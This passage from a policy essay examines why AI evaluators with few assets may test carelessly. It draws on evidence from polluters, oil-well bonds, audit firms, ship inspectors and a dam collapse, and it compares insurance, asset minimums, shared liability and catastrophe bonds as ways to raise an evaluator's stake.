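A later ruling had the opposite effect. In 2008, the *Apex Oil* decision made it harder for companies to escape some environmental liabilities through bankruptcy, so their lenders stood to lose more. According to *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022), companies near bankruptcy then released less of the chemicals that the decision covered. Pressure from lenders seems to explain the reduction.

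An AI evaluator can be a subsidiary too. If an accounting network tested AI models through a separate company with little money of its own, victims could sue that company but would probably struggle to recover money from the rest of the network. The pollution results suggest that such a company would take less care, but they are a weaker guide to how much less. The effect on pollution was modest, perhaps because the plants still had their own assets to lose and other environmental laws still applied to them. Pollution also builds up from year to year, so the owner of a dirty plant can expect a bill eventually, while an evaluator that faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe has much less reason to expect one.

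### Oil drillers who had to buy bonds

Texas made drillers responsible for more of the harm they caused. A driller is supposed to plug an oil or gas well once it stops producing, because an open well can contaminate groundwater. Many small drillers went out of business and left their wells for the state to plug. Fines were also a weak threat. In 2001 and 2002 the state failed to collect about two-thirds of its penalties for oil and gas violations, most often because the company had closed and had no assets.

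A law passed in June 2001 required every driller to have a bond, usually an insurer's promise to pay the state if the driller left a mess behind. Most drillers had previously paid the state a $100 annual "Good Guy Fee" instead. Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), which contains an early version of the main study of the law, reports that bond prices varied widely with the driller's finances and record. A financially sound firm with five average wells and a good record might pay $330 a year, while a risky firm with the same wells might pay $2,475 and might also have to put up collateral.

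Each driller had to comply with the requirement when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Drillers couldn't choose their renewal dates, which were based on the anniversary of their first application. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could therefore compare similar firms shortly before and after the requirement applied to them.

In a normal year, about 10% of drillers left the industry. The bond requirement drove out roughly another 5% to 7%. Boomhower found that the increase in exits was about 10 percentage points among the smallest two-fifths of firms and close to zero among the largest fifth. The total number of wells abandoned by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by about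 two-thirds, or closer to half when measured against neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such rule change.

The improvement came from small firms. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that large drillers' violations barely changed after the law. Some small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records tended to leave, so larger and more law-abiding firms took over much of the drilling. Part of the benefit therefore came from a change in who drilled, which is hard to separate from any extra care by the small firms that stayed.

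This is the best evidence that an inability to pay can fill an industry with firms that cause trouble. Like a small driller, a small evaluator has little to lose. It could charge less than a rival that expected to pay for its mistakes, and take work that the rival would refuse. The comparison is weaker for detecting bad work. A Texas inspector can see whether a driller has plugged a well, and an insurer can look up the driller's past violations, but nobody has a comparable record of the dangers that each AI evaluator has missed.

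Firms also find ways around such rules. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman show that low-revenue wells often pass to firms that themselves have lower revenue, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a sale. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that 84% of the bonds on federal land that it could match to wells were probably too small to pay for cleaning up all the wells they covered. An AI developer or a large audit firm could likewise pass the riskiest evaluations to a small contractor with nothing to lose.

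### Audit partners who protected their own homes

Partners in British audit firms used to have unlimited liability for the firm's debts, so they could lose their homes if a claim was large enough. From 2001 they could turn the firm into a limited liability partnership, which protects most of a partner's personal wealth. In *The consequences of protecting audit partners’ personal assets from the threat of liability*, Lennox and Li (2012) examined whether the firms that made this change became worse auditors.

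They found no evidence that audit quality fell. The firms also did not lose market share or lower their fees, as they might have if clients had thought the audits were worth less. But their mix of clients shifted towards riskier publicly traded companies.

This is the only one of these legal changes that applied to people who check other people's work, and the result appears to count against the judgment-proof argument, because the partners had less to lose but apparently took as much care as before. They may have done so because they still had a great deal at stake. The firm could still lose its capital and its reputation, and a partner's home had been at risk only if a claim exceeded everything the firm and its insurers could pay. Removing such a remote risk may have too small an effect to measure, especially since serious audit failures are rare. The firms also chose when to switch, and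 larger firms and those more exposed to lawsuits were more likely to do so. These firms may have differed from the others in ways that hid an effect.

The change in clients fits the theory better, since a capped loss also encourages people to accept work they should refuse. If evaluators behaved like these auditors, the effect would show up in the jobs they accepted, and someone looking for careless tests might not find any.

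In the United States, by contrast, He, Jiang and Wang (2025) linked audit partners' wealth to better audits in *Partner wealth and audit quality*. Clients of wealthier partners had to make fewer important corrections to their accounts and received fewer important queries from the financial regulator. The researchers measured wealth by the market value of partners' houses. They tested whether wealthy partners simply had clients with better accounts and concluded that this did not explain the result.

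They offer two explanations. Wealthy partners may work harder because they have more to lose, or they may be wealthy because they are good auditors, who tend to earn more. To the extent that the second explanation is right, making an evaluator richer would not make it more careful, although choosing a rich evaluator might still make sense.

### How likely is a lawsuit to destroy an audit firm?

The largest American audit firms say they face claims far beyond their means. On March 21, 2008, the six largest were defendants in 90 lawsuits with potential claims of at least $100 million each. Twenty-seven of the claims exceeded $1 billion and seven exceeded $10 billion. The claims totaled more than $140 billion, while the partners' capital in all six firms came to about $3.7 billion.

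These figures come from the Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the Advisory Committee on the Auditing Profession* (2008). The Center represents audit firms and wanted the committee, which advised the US Treasury, to support protecting them from catastrophic lawsuits. The $140 billion is what plaintiffs might claim, and they usually get much less. The Center concedes that the firms would probably settle many of the cases for a fraction of the amount, but argues that a single case that can't be settled could still destroy a firm, because partners and clients would leave if it looked likely to fail. The same fear motivated the proposal for catastrophe bonds to cover audit failures.

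Talley (2006), in *Cataclysmic Liability Risk Among Big Four Auditors*, describes a $2 billion lawsuit that two Japanese insurance companies brought against Deloitte over its work for Fortress Re, an aviation reinsurer that went bankrupt after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Deloitte reportedly settled for $250 million, an eighth of the claim.

Talley estimated the chance that lawsuits would destroy one of the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers). The method assumes that an audit firm collapses when its partners decide to leave, which may happen long before it runs out of money. Talley imagines a senior partner with the deciding vote, who can stay and keep the same income and pension but must then help pay the damages. Leaving avoids the damages, but the partner gives up the pension, pays part of the cost of closing the firm, and may spend a year looking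 for similar work.

The deciding partner in the calculation is about 50 years old, owns 2% of the firm, and would lose $10 million in retirement and other benefits if it closed. The 2% and $10 million figures are guesses, because the firms publish little about their finances. Those benefits alone would give the partner a reason to keep the firm open until damages reached $500 million, when paying a 2% share would equal the $10 million loss. After including incomes and the other costs, Talley estimates that partners would close the firm once damages reached somewhere between $454 million and $2.15 billion.

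Talley then estimated how often a firm might face damages that large, using records of American class actions from 1994 to 2005 in which investors alleged securities fraud. About 8% of these cases named one of the biggest audit firms. In the 79 cases whose outcome for the auditor was known, the auditor paid nothing about 16% of the time. When auditors paid, a typical amount was about $13 million, but a few settlements were in the hundreds of millions. Investors sue more often when share prices swing widely, so the number of future cases depends on the stock market.

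The table gives the chance that at least one of the four firms would fail if market volatility were close to its average since 1950.

| Damages at which partners would close the firm | Chance of a failure within one year | Chance of a failure within five years |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | 22% | 70% |
| $500 million | 6.5% | 29% |
| $1 billion | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| $2 billion | 0.3% | 1.7% |

The answer depends heavily on how much the partners would tolerate. Talley warns that the estimates could be wrong in either direction. They leave out legal costs, other kinds of lawsuit and damage to a firm's reputation, which would make failure more likely. But they also ignore the firms' ability to raise fees, drop risky clients and do better audits. None of the four firms failed in the next five years, even though those years included a financial crisis. That makes the $250 million threshold look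 too low, but we can't learn much from it about the other thresholds.

*The Potential for Catastrophic Auditor Litigation* (Donelson, 2013) used better information, because the firms had since disclosed more about their settlements, legal costs and finances. It estimated only a 0.6% chance that at least one of the Big Four would face ruinous litigation within five years, assuming that partners would accept losses up to the value of the firm's annual income, their retirement benefits and the cost of winding up. If the firms abolished the retirement benefits, the chance could rise to 14.1%.

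The pensions do a lot to keep the firms in business, because partners who are owed a pension have a reason to help pay for a colleague's mistake. Most AI evaluators have no similar arrangement. Their staff could leave the day after a lawsuit, so a much smaller claim would probably put the organisation out of business.

Donelson's estimate is good evidence against the industry's warning that lawsuits are about to destroy it, but much weaker evidence that auditors can pay for the harm they do. Settlements depend partly on what the defendant can afford. Talley notes that the fear of bankrupting a firm may hold settlements down, and that plaintiffs' lawyers may not want to destroy an industry they expect to sue again. People seldom insist on money a firm doesn't have, so a judgment-proof firm can be in no danger of collapse. If investors lose $10 billion and settle for $200 million because the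 auditor has no more to give, the auditor survives and the case is recorded as a $200 million loss.

### Arthur Andersen and ChuoAoyama

Two large audit firms collapsed in the 2000s, and in both cases losing clients and partners did more damage than court-ordered payments. Arthur Andersen, brought down by fraud at its client Enron, was one of the world's five largest audit firms. It had revenue of about $9.3 billion in 2001, while Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000. The usual argument that no single client is worth a firm's reputation implies that Andersen should have been very hard to corrupt. Yet even before the Enron scandal, in June 2001, it had paid a $7 million fine over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company that had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion.

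Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had destroyed documents about Enron, and the government prosecuted the whole firm for obstructing justice. Clients left, and a jury convicted the firm in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but little of the firm remained by then.

Lawsuits against Andersen gave little warning of its collapse. In Talley's records, investors sued it somewhat less often than they sued its large rivals, even before the collapse, so anyone judging its work by these lawsuits would have thought it slightly better than average.

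Andersen's collapse hurt some of its people more than others. Retired partners lost their pensions, and new partners still owed as much as $250,000 on loans they had taken out to join. One partner with twenty years at the firm lost $3 million just before retiring. But Deloitte alone hired 299 partners and more than 2,200 staff from Andersen, and firms that took on whole teams often replaced up to $100,000 of the capital each partner had lost. The people who had brought in the most clients were therefore among the easiest to rehire, whatever part they had played in the firm's decisions. If AI evaluators follow the same pattern, the people with the best connections to developers will have the least to fear from a scandal.

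It is hard to say why Andersen's clients left. They may have thought its audits were no longer worth having. They may also have feared being left without an auditor, since a convicted firm could not go on auditing public companies, or realized that a firm facing huge lawsuits would have little money to compensate them if their own audits went wrong. The United States has so much litigation that it is difficult to isolate the effect of reputation.

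Auditors in Japan had little to fear from lawsuits, so if clients left a discredited auditor there, fear of litigation was probably not the reason. In May 2006, regulators suspended ChuoAoyama, the Japanese affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) and one of the country's largest audit firms, for two months over its part in a huge accounting fraud at Kanebo, a cosmetics company. The economists Douglas Skinner and Suraj Srinivasan found that about a quarter of its clients left. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Audit Firms Care about Reputation?*, PwC set up a new Japanese firm with partners it considered untainted. ChuoAoyama renamed itself Misuzu, and PwC shut it down after another major fraud came to light.

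Skinner and Srinivasan conclude that clients value an auditor's reputation for quality, and that PwC acted because it feared for its own reputation. Their account of what followed the scandal is fair, but the suspension also gave clients a practical reason to change auditors, since ChuoAoyama couldn't audit them while it lasted, though three-quarters of them stayed.

Chicago Booth's article gives reasons to doubt that large audit firms worry about their reputations at all. It cites KPMG, which kept its US government contracts after admitting to tax-shelter crimes in 2005, and Ernst & Young, which the US Treasury hired in 2008 even though the firm had audited Lehman Brothers, the bank whose failure deepened the financial crisis. Only four firms can audit the largest companies, so a client that drops one has few alternatives. Few organisations can test the most capable AI models either, so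 a discredited evaluator might keep more of its work than the size of its mistake would suggest.

The Andersen and ChuoAoyama cases show that a scandal can destroy an audit firm's valuable franchise, in one case with lawsuits playing very little part. But having that franchise to lose did not stop either firm's bad audits.

### Inspectors whose fees were tiny compared with the harm

Ship inspectors have a problem much like an AI evaluator's. Private organisations called classification societies inspect ships and certify that they meet technical standards. The shipowner pays for the certificate, and insurers, ports and governments rely on it. The fee is small compared with the cost of a shipwreck, which can reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

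In 1984 the American Bureau of Shipping certified the *Sundancer*, a ferry that its owner, Sundance Cruises, had turned into a cruise ship. Soon afterwards the ship hit a rock off the coast of British Columbia, flooded and was a total loss. Sundance sued the Bureau for $264 million, saying it should have noticed defects that let the water spread. The claim was about 3,100 times the Bureau's fee of $85,000.

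A federal appeals court ruled for the Bureau in 1993. It took the gap between the fee and the claim as strong evidence that neither side had meant the Bureau to bear such a risk. It also held that a shipowner is responsible for the condition of its own ship and can't treat a certificate as a guarantee that the ship is sound. An AI developer that sued its evaluator would probably face both arguments.

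Unlike Sundance, Spain was not the Bureau's customer. In November 2002 the *Prestige*, an oil tanker that the Bureau had certified, broke apart and sank off the Spanish coast, spilling more than 60,000 tonnes of fuel oil. Spain sued the Bureau in New York for more than $1 billion, arguing that it had been reckless. The trial court decided in 2010 that a classification society owes no duty to avoid recklessness to countries whose coasts a ship might pollute. In 2012 the appeals court left that question open but ruled against Spain because it found the evidence too weak to show that recklessness by the Bureau had caused the wreck.

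After an AI catastrophe, the public would be in Spain's position. It would have no contract with the evaluator, and it would have to prove that the evaluator owed it some duty of care and that better tests would have prevented the disaster. The Bureau's wealth did not matter, because the courts did not hold it liable. An evaluator's chance of losing the part of its stake that a court could reach may therefore be close to zero, even when everyone knows who signed the certificate.

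On January 25, 2019, a mining dam owned by Vale collapsed at Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had declared the dam stable in 2018. Investigators later found e-mails in which the inspectors worried about whether the dam met the usual safety margin and about pressure from Vale to approve it. Prosecutors allege that Vale had earlier dropped another engineering firm that would not approve the dam. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility.

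Vale agreed in 2021 to pay about $7 billion in compensation and repairs, more than twice TÜV SÜD's annual revenue at the time. Prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide in 2020, five of them from TÜV SÜD, and the case restarted in federal court in 2023. The town and victims' relatives also sued TÜV SÜD's German parent company in Munich, where the first hearing took place in September 2021. Six years after the collapse, neither case had produced a verdict.

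People traced this failure to the inspector almost at once, and police arrested two of its engineers within days. Yet TÜV SÜD's revenue grew from about €2.5 billion in 2018 to more than €3 billion in 2023. Most of the customers who use it for other inspections, such as those of lifts, cars and factories, evidently stayed. A large company may lose little over one terrible inspection, even if it has plenty to lose in principle. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that an accounting network would risk its whole business on its AI evaluations.

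### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Collections of famous failures leave out the dams that an inspector refused to approve and the owner then repaired, so we can't use them to estimate how common careless inspection is. Suppose inspectors check 9,000 dams carefully and 1,000 carelessly. If one in 1,000 of the carefully inspected dams fails, and one in 100 of the others, there will be 9 failures after careful inspections and 10 after careless ones. Someone who studied only the failures would conclude that most inspections are careless, when only a tenth are.

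These cases also can't show whether a larger stake would have helped. Andersen had an enormous franchise and failed, but other firms with large franchises may have resisted the same temptation many times without anyone hearing about it. Measuring the effect of a stake would require comparing failure rates among firms that do similar work but have different amounts to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a similar criticism of research on whether insurers make their customers safer, where both camps have mostly collected examples that support their own view.

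A record with no catastrophes would be just as hard to interpret. If each lax evaluation raised the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, a thousand of them would have about a 90% chance of causing none. The studies of polluters and drillers avoid these problems because they count ordinary harm at thousands of firms and have a comparison group. Researchers can't make a similar count for a catastrophe that has never happened.

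## Insurance and shared liability as ways to enlarge the stake

Evaluators have little to lose, but lawmakers could also put at risk some of the much larger sums held by insurers, AI developers, investors and governments. Texas made small oil drillers safer this way by requiring them to buy bonds. A rare catastrophe is a harder case than groundwater pollution from drilling, which is fairly common. The extra money prevents harm only if someone who would lose it can influence how thoroughly the evaluator tests.

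### Why firms with few assets don't buy full insurance

A firm with few assets has little reason to buy liability insurance, because most of the premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave with its victims. In Shavell's example of an injurer with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm, 70% of the premium for full cover pays for the $70,000 that the injurer doesn't have. Suppose the chance of an accident is 10%. Full cover priced at the insurer's expected payout costs $10,000, but without insurance the injurer expects to lose only $3,000.

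An injurer who cares only about average costs buys no insurance. A risk-averse injurer may buy full cover to avoid ruin, but only if it has enough assets. Under a negligence rule, nobody in Shavell's model buys insurance, because an injurer who would want cover does better to take the required care and avoid liability. Real courts make mistakes, so careful firms have some reason to insure.

An evaluator has even less reason to insure, because a policy pays damages but doesn't bring back lost clients. The evaluator with $34 million at stake could lose only $4 million of it in court. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of owing victims $1 billion, full cover would cost at least $1 million a year and protect an expected $4,000 of its own money.

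### What compulsory insurance does to care

Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. Shavell proved that compulsory full cover leads injurers to take efficient care if insurers can observe how careful they are and set premiums accordingly, but to take no care at all if insurers can't observe this.

In the earlier example, a $4,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 15% to 5%. An insurer that can check for the precaution lowers its premium from $15,000 to $5,000. The injurer then saves $10,000, the full reduction in expected harm, and so takes the precaution. An insurer that can't check charges the same premium either way, so the precaution saves the injurer nothing. An injurer with $50,000 would take the precaution if uninsured, because it reduces its own expected loss by $5,000, but would skip it under compulsory insurance if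 the insurer couldn't check.

Compulsory insurance still discourages people from dangerous activities that aren't worth the risk. The insurer in the example expects carelessness and charges $15,000, so someone who would gain only $6,000 from the activity gives it up. Shavell also mentions that the Soviet Union did the opposite and barred liability insurance, apparently because officials feared it would weaken deterrence.

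Insurers would find an evaluator's care as hard to observe as courts would, although they could check it before anything went wrong. They would need a second team with the same skills to judge how thorough the work had been. But insurance would probably reduce an evaluator's care less than Shavell's model implies, because most of an evaluator's stake is its reputation, which the policy doesn't cover. Compulsory insurance would therefore compensate victims up to the policy limit without changing evaluators' behaviour very much.

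### Requiring evaluators to own more

A government could instead let only firms with a minimum amount of assets do dangerous work. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares this policy with mandatory insurance. A minimum keeps out the firms that would take the least care, and it doesn't make the remaining firms less careful. But it also keeps out some firms that ought to take part. Suppose a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of harm but causes only $100,000 on average. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude firms that could easily pay for the average harm. The best minimum is therefore always lower than the possible harm.

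The best insurance requirement does better than the best asset minimum if insurers can observe care, but the minimum may do better if they can't. This is partly because paying the premium leaves the injurer with less to lose. In Shavell's example, with his figures put into thousands of dollars, someone with $50,000 could cause $100,000 of harm and can spend $2,490 on care to lower the probability from 15% to 10%. Without insurance, care saves the person an expected $2,500 (5% of $50,000), so it is worth taking. If the law requires about $87,000 in assets and insurance combined, the person pays a premium of about $4,000 and has $46,000 left to lose. Care then saves only $2,300, which is less than it costs, so the person stops taking it.

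A minimum asset requirement for AI evaluators would at least change their own incentives. If the law made the evaluator in the earlier examples hold another $100 million, careful work would be worth its cost to the evaluator when it lowered the probability of disaster by at least 1.3 percentage points, rather than 4. That could improve tests for fairly likely harms, such as ordinary security flaws.

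A minimum stake would do little about rare harms. Setting it at $1 billion would exclude METR and probably every other specialist, leaving the work to the big accounting networks. It would also add only $100,000 to what an evaluator gains by reducing the probability of harm by 1 in 10,000, while careful work costs the evaluator $2 million.

### Insurers in place of auditors

Weil wants developers to carry the insurance and insurers to take over judging whether AI systems are safe. A government would decide how much cover each developer needs and check that insurers can pay claims, neither of which requires knowing which models are dangerous. The insurer would base its premium on what the developer's models can do, how customers use them and how well they perform in safety tests. It would charge more for systems that are hard to assess and could refuse to continue the policy until the developer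 fixed a problem. A new training run or a decision to let anyone download a model would trigger a new review.

The insurer could hire its own specialists or pay an outside evaluator, whose client would then lose money when an evaluation is wrong. In the early 2000s, legal scholars made a similar proposal for company accounts: companies would insure their financial statements and let the insurer choose the auditor.

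Weil's model is Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, as AI developers pay for some evaluations. Weil argues that this arrangement works because a manufacturer's customers are usually the people its products might injure, so they demand safe products. But much of the risk from AI falls on people who never bought anything from the developer.

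This proposal removes much of the gain from leniency. In the trillion-dollar example, an insurer that gained nothing from leniency would pay for the careful work once it had $10 billion at stake, half of what the evaluator needed. Insurers still have some reason to be lenient, because charging too much can lose them the developer to a competitor, but an insurer that underprices likely harms soon has to pay the claims.

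An insurer may have too little reason to pay for careful testing when a harm is very unlikely but far larger than its capital. Suppose an insurer with $5 billion of capital faces a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion loss. It can't lose more than its capital, so it has reason to include only $500,000 in its premium for this risk (0.01% of $5 billion), although society's expected loss is $100 million. If careful testing cost $1 million and removed the danger completely, it would save the insurer only $500,000, or $200,000 if the policy paid out at most $2 billion.

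Weil concedes that insurers would then have "no more at stake than a paid auditor." This is slightly too strong, since an insurer with $5 billion has a hundred times as much at stake as an evaluator with $50 million, but even $5 billion is far too little for a risk this rare. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and pay for false ones, and would keep public oversight for the risks that premiums leave out.

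Weil also expects insurance to reduce the largest risks indirectly, because the same precautions often prevent both ordinary losses and catastrophes. The example is a July 2026 security breach at Hugging Face involving OpenAI, which revealed weakened safeguards and poor containment. Both failures would matter in far worse incidents. This is a good argument for better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, but a weaker one for testing whether a model could help design a pathogen, because such tests might never prevent an ordinary insurance claim.

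### When insurance makes its customers safer

Insurance makes people safer only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the policyholder's weaker incentive to avoid them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when that is likely for AI developers. Its author, Cristian Trout, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research. Trout finds the most room for improvement in preventing catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers and ordinary competition do little to prevent them.

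The details of an insurance requirement matter. Suppose a law made many AI companies carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete for the new business, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait to see what claims arrived. Large developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, so they would be paying premiums to themselves.

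Trout would instead require only the few most advanced developers to insure, and only against named catastrophes. Each would need about $2 billion or more in cover from a financially strong insurer other than a captive it owns. The policy couldn't exclude risks such as biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Because the insurer would have a lot of money at risk on a few customers, it would have good reason to study each one closely.

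Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell these policies. Based on conversations with people in the industry, Trout expects that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. They would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The government could then press developers to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) or force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly.

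Mutual insurers have the best record of preventing losses, partly because members who pay for one another's accidents have reason to monitor each other. A mutual of AI developers would still belong to the companies that the evaluators examine. Each member would want strict tests for its rivals and lenient ones for itself. A mutual would be better than letting each developer choose its own evaluator, but members could still go easy on one another.

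Nuclear insurance is an encouraging precedent. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly, and bases its premiums partly on the results. Insurers' record with new dangers is more mixed. They seem to have priced large cyberattacks reasonably well. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack alone caused $3 billion of insured losses, American cyber insurers paid out about 32% of their premium income. But terrorism insurers did not foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, and many business insurers did not expect to pay for closures during COVID-19. Trout concludes that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have thought of, even when the odds are uncertain, but badly with unforeseen ones.

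Critics of AI insurance note that cyber insurers have struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones. AI insurers might likewise set premiums by a developer's size and line of business. Trout replies that even crude premiums would discourage companies from deploying AI too widely. This is probably true, but it is the same limited benefit Shavell found when insurers can't observe care. A developer that pays $150 million a year for coverage has no reason to commission better tests unless they would lower its premium.

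A stake of $2 billion may not be enough. Trout suggests that a sufficiently high limit would do little to weaken care, because safety efforts probably stop responding to larger losses at some point. But the earlier formula for spending on rigour implies that raising the stake from $2 billion to $20 billion would remove nine-tenths of the remaining expected harm, unless useful tests ran out first.

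### Making evaluators pay for part of the damage

Insurance for developers affects evaluators only through the people who hire them. A law could act on evaluators directly by making them liable for some of the harm. Partnoy's *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001) proposed this for the auditors, banks and law firms that help companies sell shares. Each firm would agree in advance to pay a percentage of whatever the company later paid for securities fraud connected with that firm's part of the work. The firm would have to publish the percentage, and the law would set a minimum, such as 1% to 5% or the firm's fee. The firm would be liable however careful it had been, so courts wouldn't have to spend time and money on that question.

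Under John Coffee's alternative, regulators would cap a gatekeeper's liability at a multiple of the highest annual revenue it had recently received from the client. Partnoy noted in a reply that this would turn gatekeepers into insurers with capped obligations.

Neither proposal increases the most a small AI evaluator could lose. Suppose a developer pays $100 billion after a catastrophe, and its evaluator had agreed to pay 5%. The evaluator owes $5 billion, but a court can take only $4 million from it. Under Coffee's rule, if the evaluator's highest annual earnings from the developer were $2 million and the multiple was ten, it would owe $20 million, still five times what a court could take. Under either rule, victims could more easily collect what the evaluator has, because they wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

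A big accounting network might be able to pay $5 billion. Lowering the chance of that payment by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $500,000 to it, less than the $1 million that careful work costs. Partnoy's percentage also applies only to what the client pays, so if the catastrophe bankrupted the developer, the evaluator would owe less. As Partnoy acknowledges, a gatekeeper that could insure against its entire liability would have no reason to fear it.

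Langenbucher argues against strict liability for AI gatekeepers. Financial auditors check accounts against established rules, but experts still disagree about what it means for an AI system to be fair or explainable. That disagreement makes lawsuits hard to predict and insurance expensive. Gatekeepers who fear liability might demand pointless precautions. The public may also read a narrow certificate as a promise that the whole product is safe, even though the evaluator had only limited access to it and wasn't in the best position to prevent the harm. Langenbucher prefers public testing methods, clear certificates and rules on gatekeepers' independence.

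Langenbucher's point about access is strong for an evaluator that had ten days and an ordinary customer's account, but weaker for one that spent months inside the company. The worry about excessive caution seems misplaced for rare catastrophes, because an expected loss of $5,000 is too small to make an evaluator overly cautious. These objections have more force for common disputes, such as whether software for screening job applicants is biased.

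The EU's AI Act already requires notified bodies, organisations that a government designates to check certain high-risk AI systems, to take out appropriate liability insurance. Langenbucher notes that the Act doesn't say whether this insurance must cover claims by the public. It more likely covers claims by the company that hired the notified body.

A scandal over breast implants shows how uncertain victims' claims against an inspector are. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, had certified its quality controls without making surprise visits or checking its purchase records. The EU's highest court let each country decide whether patients could claim damages from the inspector. Germany's federal court found that TÜV Rheinland had met its obligations, while French courts held it liable for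 negligence over the same conduct. Liability insurance for inspectors does not help victims in a country whose courts find the inspector not liable.

Lawmakers could also make a parent company liable for harm caused by its evaluation subsidiary. This would put the parent's assets at stake as well as the subsidiary's, and the parent could order more careful work. Shavell (2005) finds that such liability improves care when the parent can observe what the subsidiary does, which it usually can. Parent liability wouldn't help with METR or other independent specialists, which have no parent company.

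### Other developers' money

AI developers have the largest private fortunes that a court judgment could reach. Under Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, if one developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover part of the shortfall. Weil favours this for harms too large to insure, because it would make more assets available to pay a judgment and give each company a reason to care how safely its rivals behave.

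Suppose a catastrophe does $1 trillion of harm. The developer responsible pays $400 billion, and six others pay $100 billion each. Careful testing that lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 is then worth $40 million to the first developer and $10 million to each of the six. Any of them would gain by paying $1 million for this testing. But each might wait for another to pay, and the first developer might not let its rivals' evaluators in.

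The evaluator would still have only $50 million at stake, but if all seven companies chose it together, it could no longer please its clients by being lenient to one of them. This could be the most useful effect of shared liability on evaluators. Shared liability could cover only what the developers could jointly pay after the disaster, probably much less than their market value before it.

American nuclear operators already share liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each operator carries ordinary insurance, and if an accident costs more than that covers, the operators of all licensed reactors pay an assessment. The total available is roughly $16 billion. Reducing the risk of losing all of it by 1 in 10,000 is worth about $1.6 million to the industry, but less than $20,000 per reactor. No single operator would pay $1 million for a better inspection of a competitor's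 plant, but a joint inspector acting for all of them might. A pool of AI developers with a similar liability limit would also need a joint inspector.

### Investors and taxpayers

Investors could supply more money through the catastrophe bonds that Cunningham proposed for audit firms. They would put cash into a fund in return for a high rate of interest, but lose the cash if the firm faced an enormous claim. The bonds could cover a claim only up to the amount sold. Price is likely to be an obstacle for AI evaluators. If investors wanted 3% a year on top of ordinary interest, $1 billion of bonds would cost $30 million a year, more than the $20 million that the evaluator in the earlier example bills its clients.

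The bonds would put investors' money at risk rather than the evaluator's. They would give the evaluator a reason to be careful only if investors charged careless evaluators more, but investors would have as much trouble judging an evaluation as everyone else. An audit firm with billions of dollars to protect might become less careful, because the bonds would cover part of the losses from its mistakes.

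Governments have the most money. The US government shares the cost of terrorist attacks with insurers under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which caps total payments at $100 billion a year. Weil notes that Congress could set a different limit for AI, though a $16 trillion loss would be about half of America's annual output.

A government guarantee helps victims but does not by itself make anyone more careful, and companies that expect a rescue may take bigger risks. Trout considers national compensation funds the worst form of insurance in this respect. For example, one American oil spill fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so careful and careless companies pay the same rate.

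The government could instead charge each developer according to the danger it creates. For a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion loss, the fee would be $100 million, and a developer that removed the danger would owe nothing. Of the arrangements discussed here, only this one could make a developer pay for the full expected harm of a catastrophe that no company could afford. To set the fee, however, the government would have to know the probability, and it would probably rely on an evaluator to estimate it.

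The table shows how much careful testing would be worth to the people whose money is at risk if it lowered the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The testing costs $1 million, not counting any business the evaluator loses by being strict.

| Arrangement | Whose incentives change | New ceiling | Value of careful testing to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody's | $50 million, the evaluator's own stake | $5,000 |
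| Evaluators must hold another $1 billion | The evaluator's | $1.05 billion | $105,000 |
| A big accounting network is liable for 5% of a developer's $100 billion payment | The evaluator's | $5 billion, plus any lost business | $500,000 or more |
| Developers must buy $2 billion of insurance | The insurer's, and the developer's if care lowers the premium | $2 billion for the insurer | $200,000 |
| Evaluators sell $1 billion of catastrophe bonds | Investors', and the evaluator's if care lowers the interest rate | $1 billion for the investors | $100,000 |
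| Developers form a nuclear-style pool | The developers' | About $16 billion | $1.6 million for all of them together |
| Developers share the whole cost | The developers' | Whatever they can jointly pay | Up to $100 million for all of them together |
| The government pays for the damage | The developer's, but only if it pays a fee based on risk | What the state can tax and borrow | $100 million, for taxpayers or through the fee |

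## Penalties and controls that do not wait for a catastrophe

Insurance and shared liability put more money at risk, but nobody loses that money until a catastrophe happens. An inspector who catches an evaluator doing lax work can take away its stake much sooner, so a small stake may be enough to deter such work.

### The arithmetic of inspection

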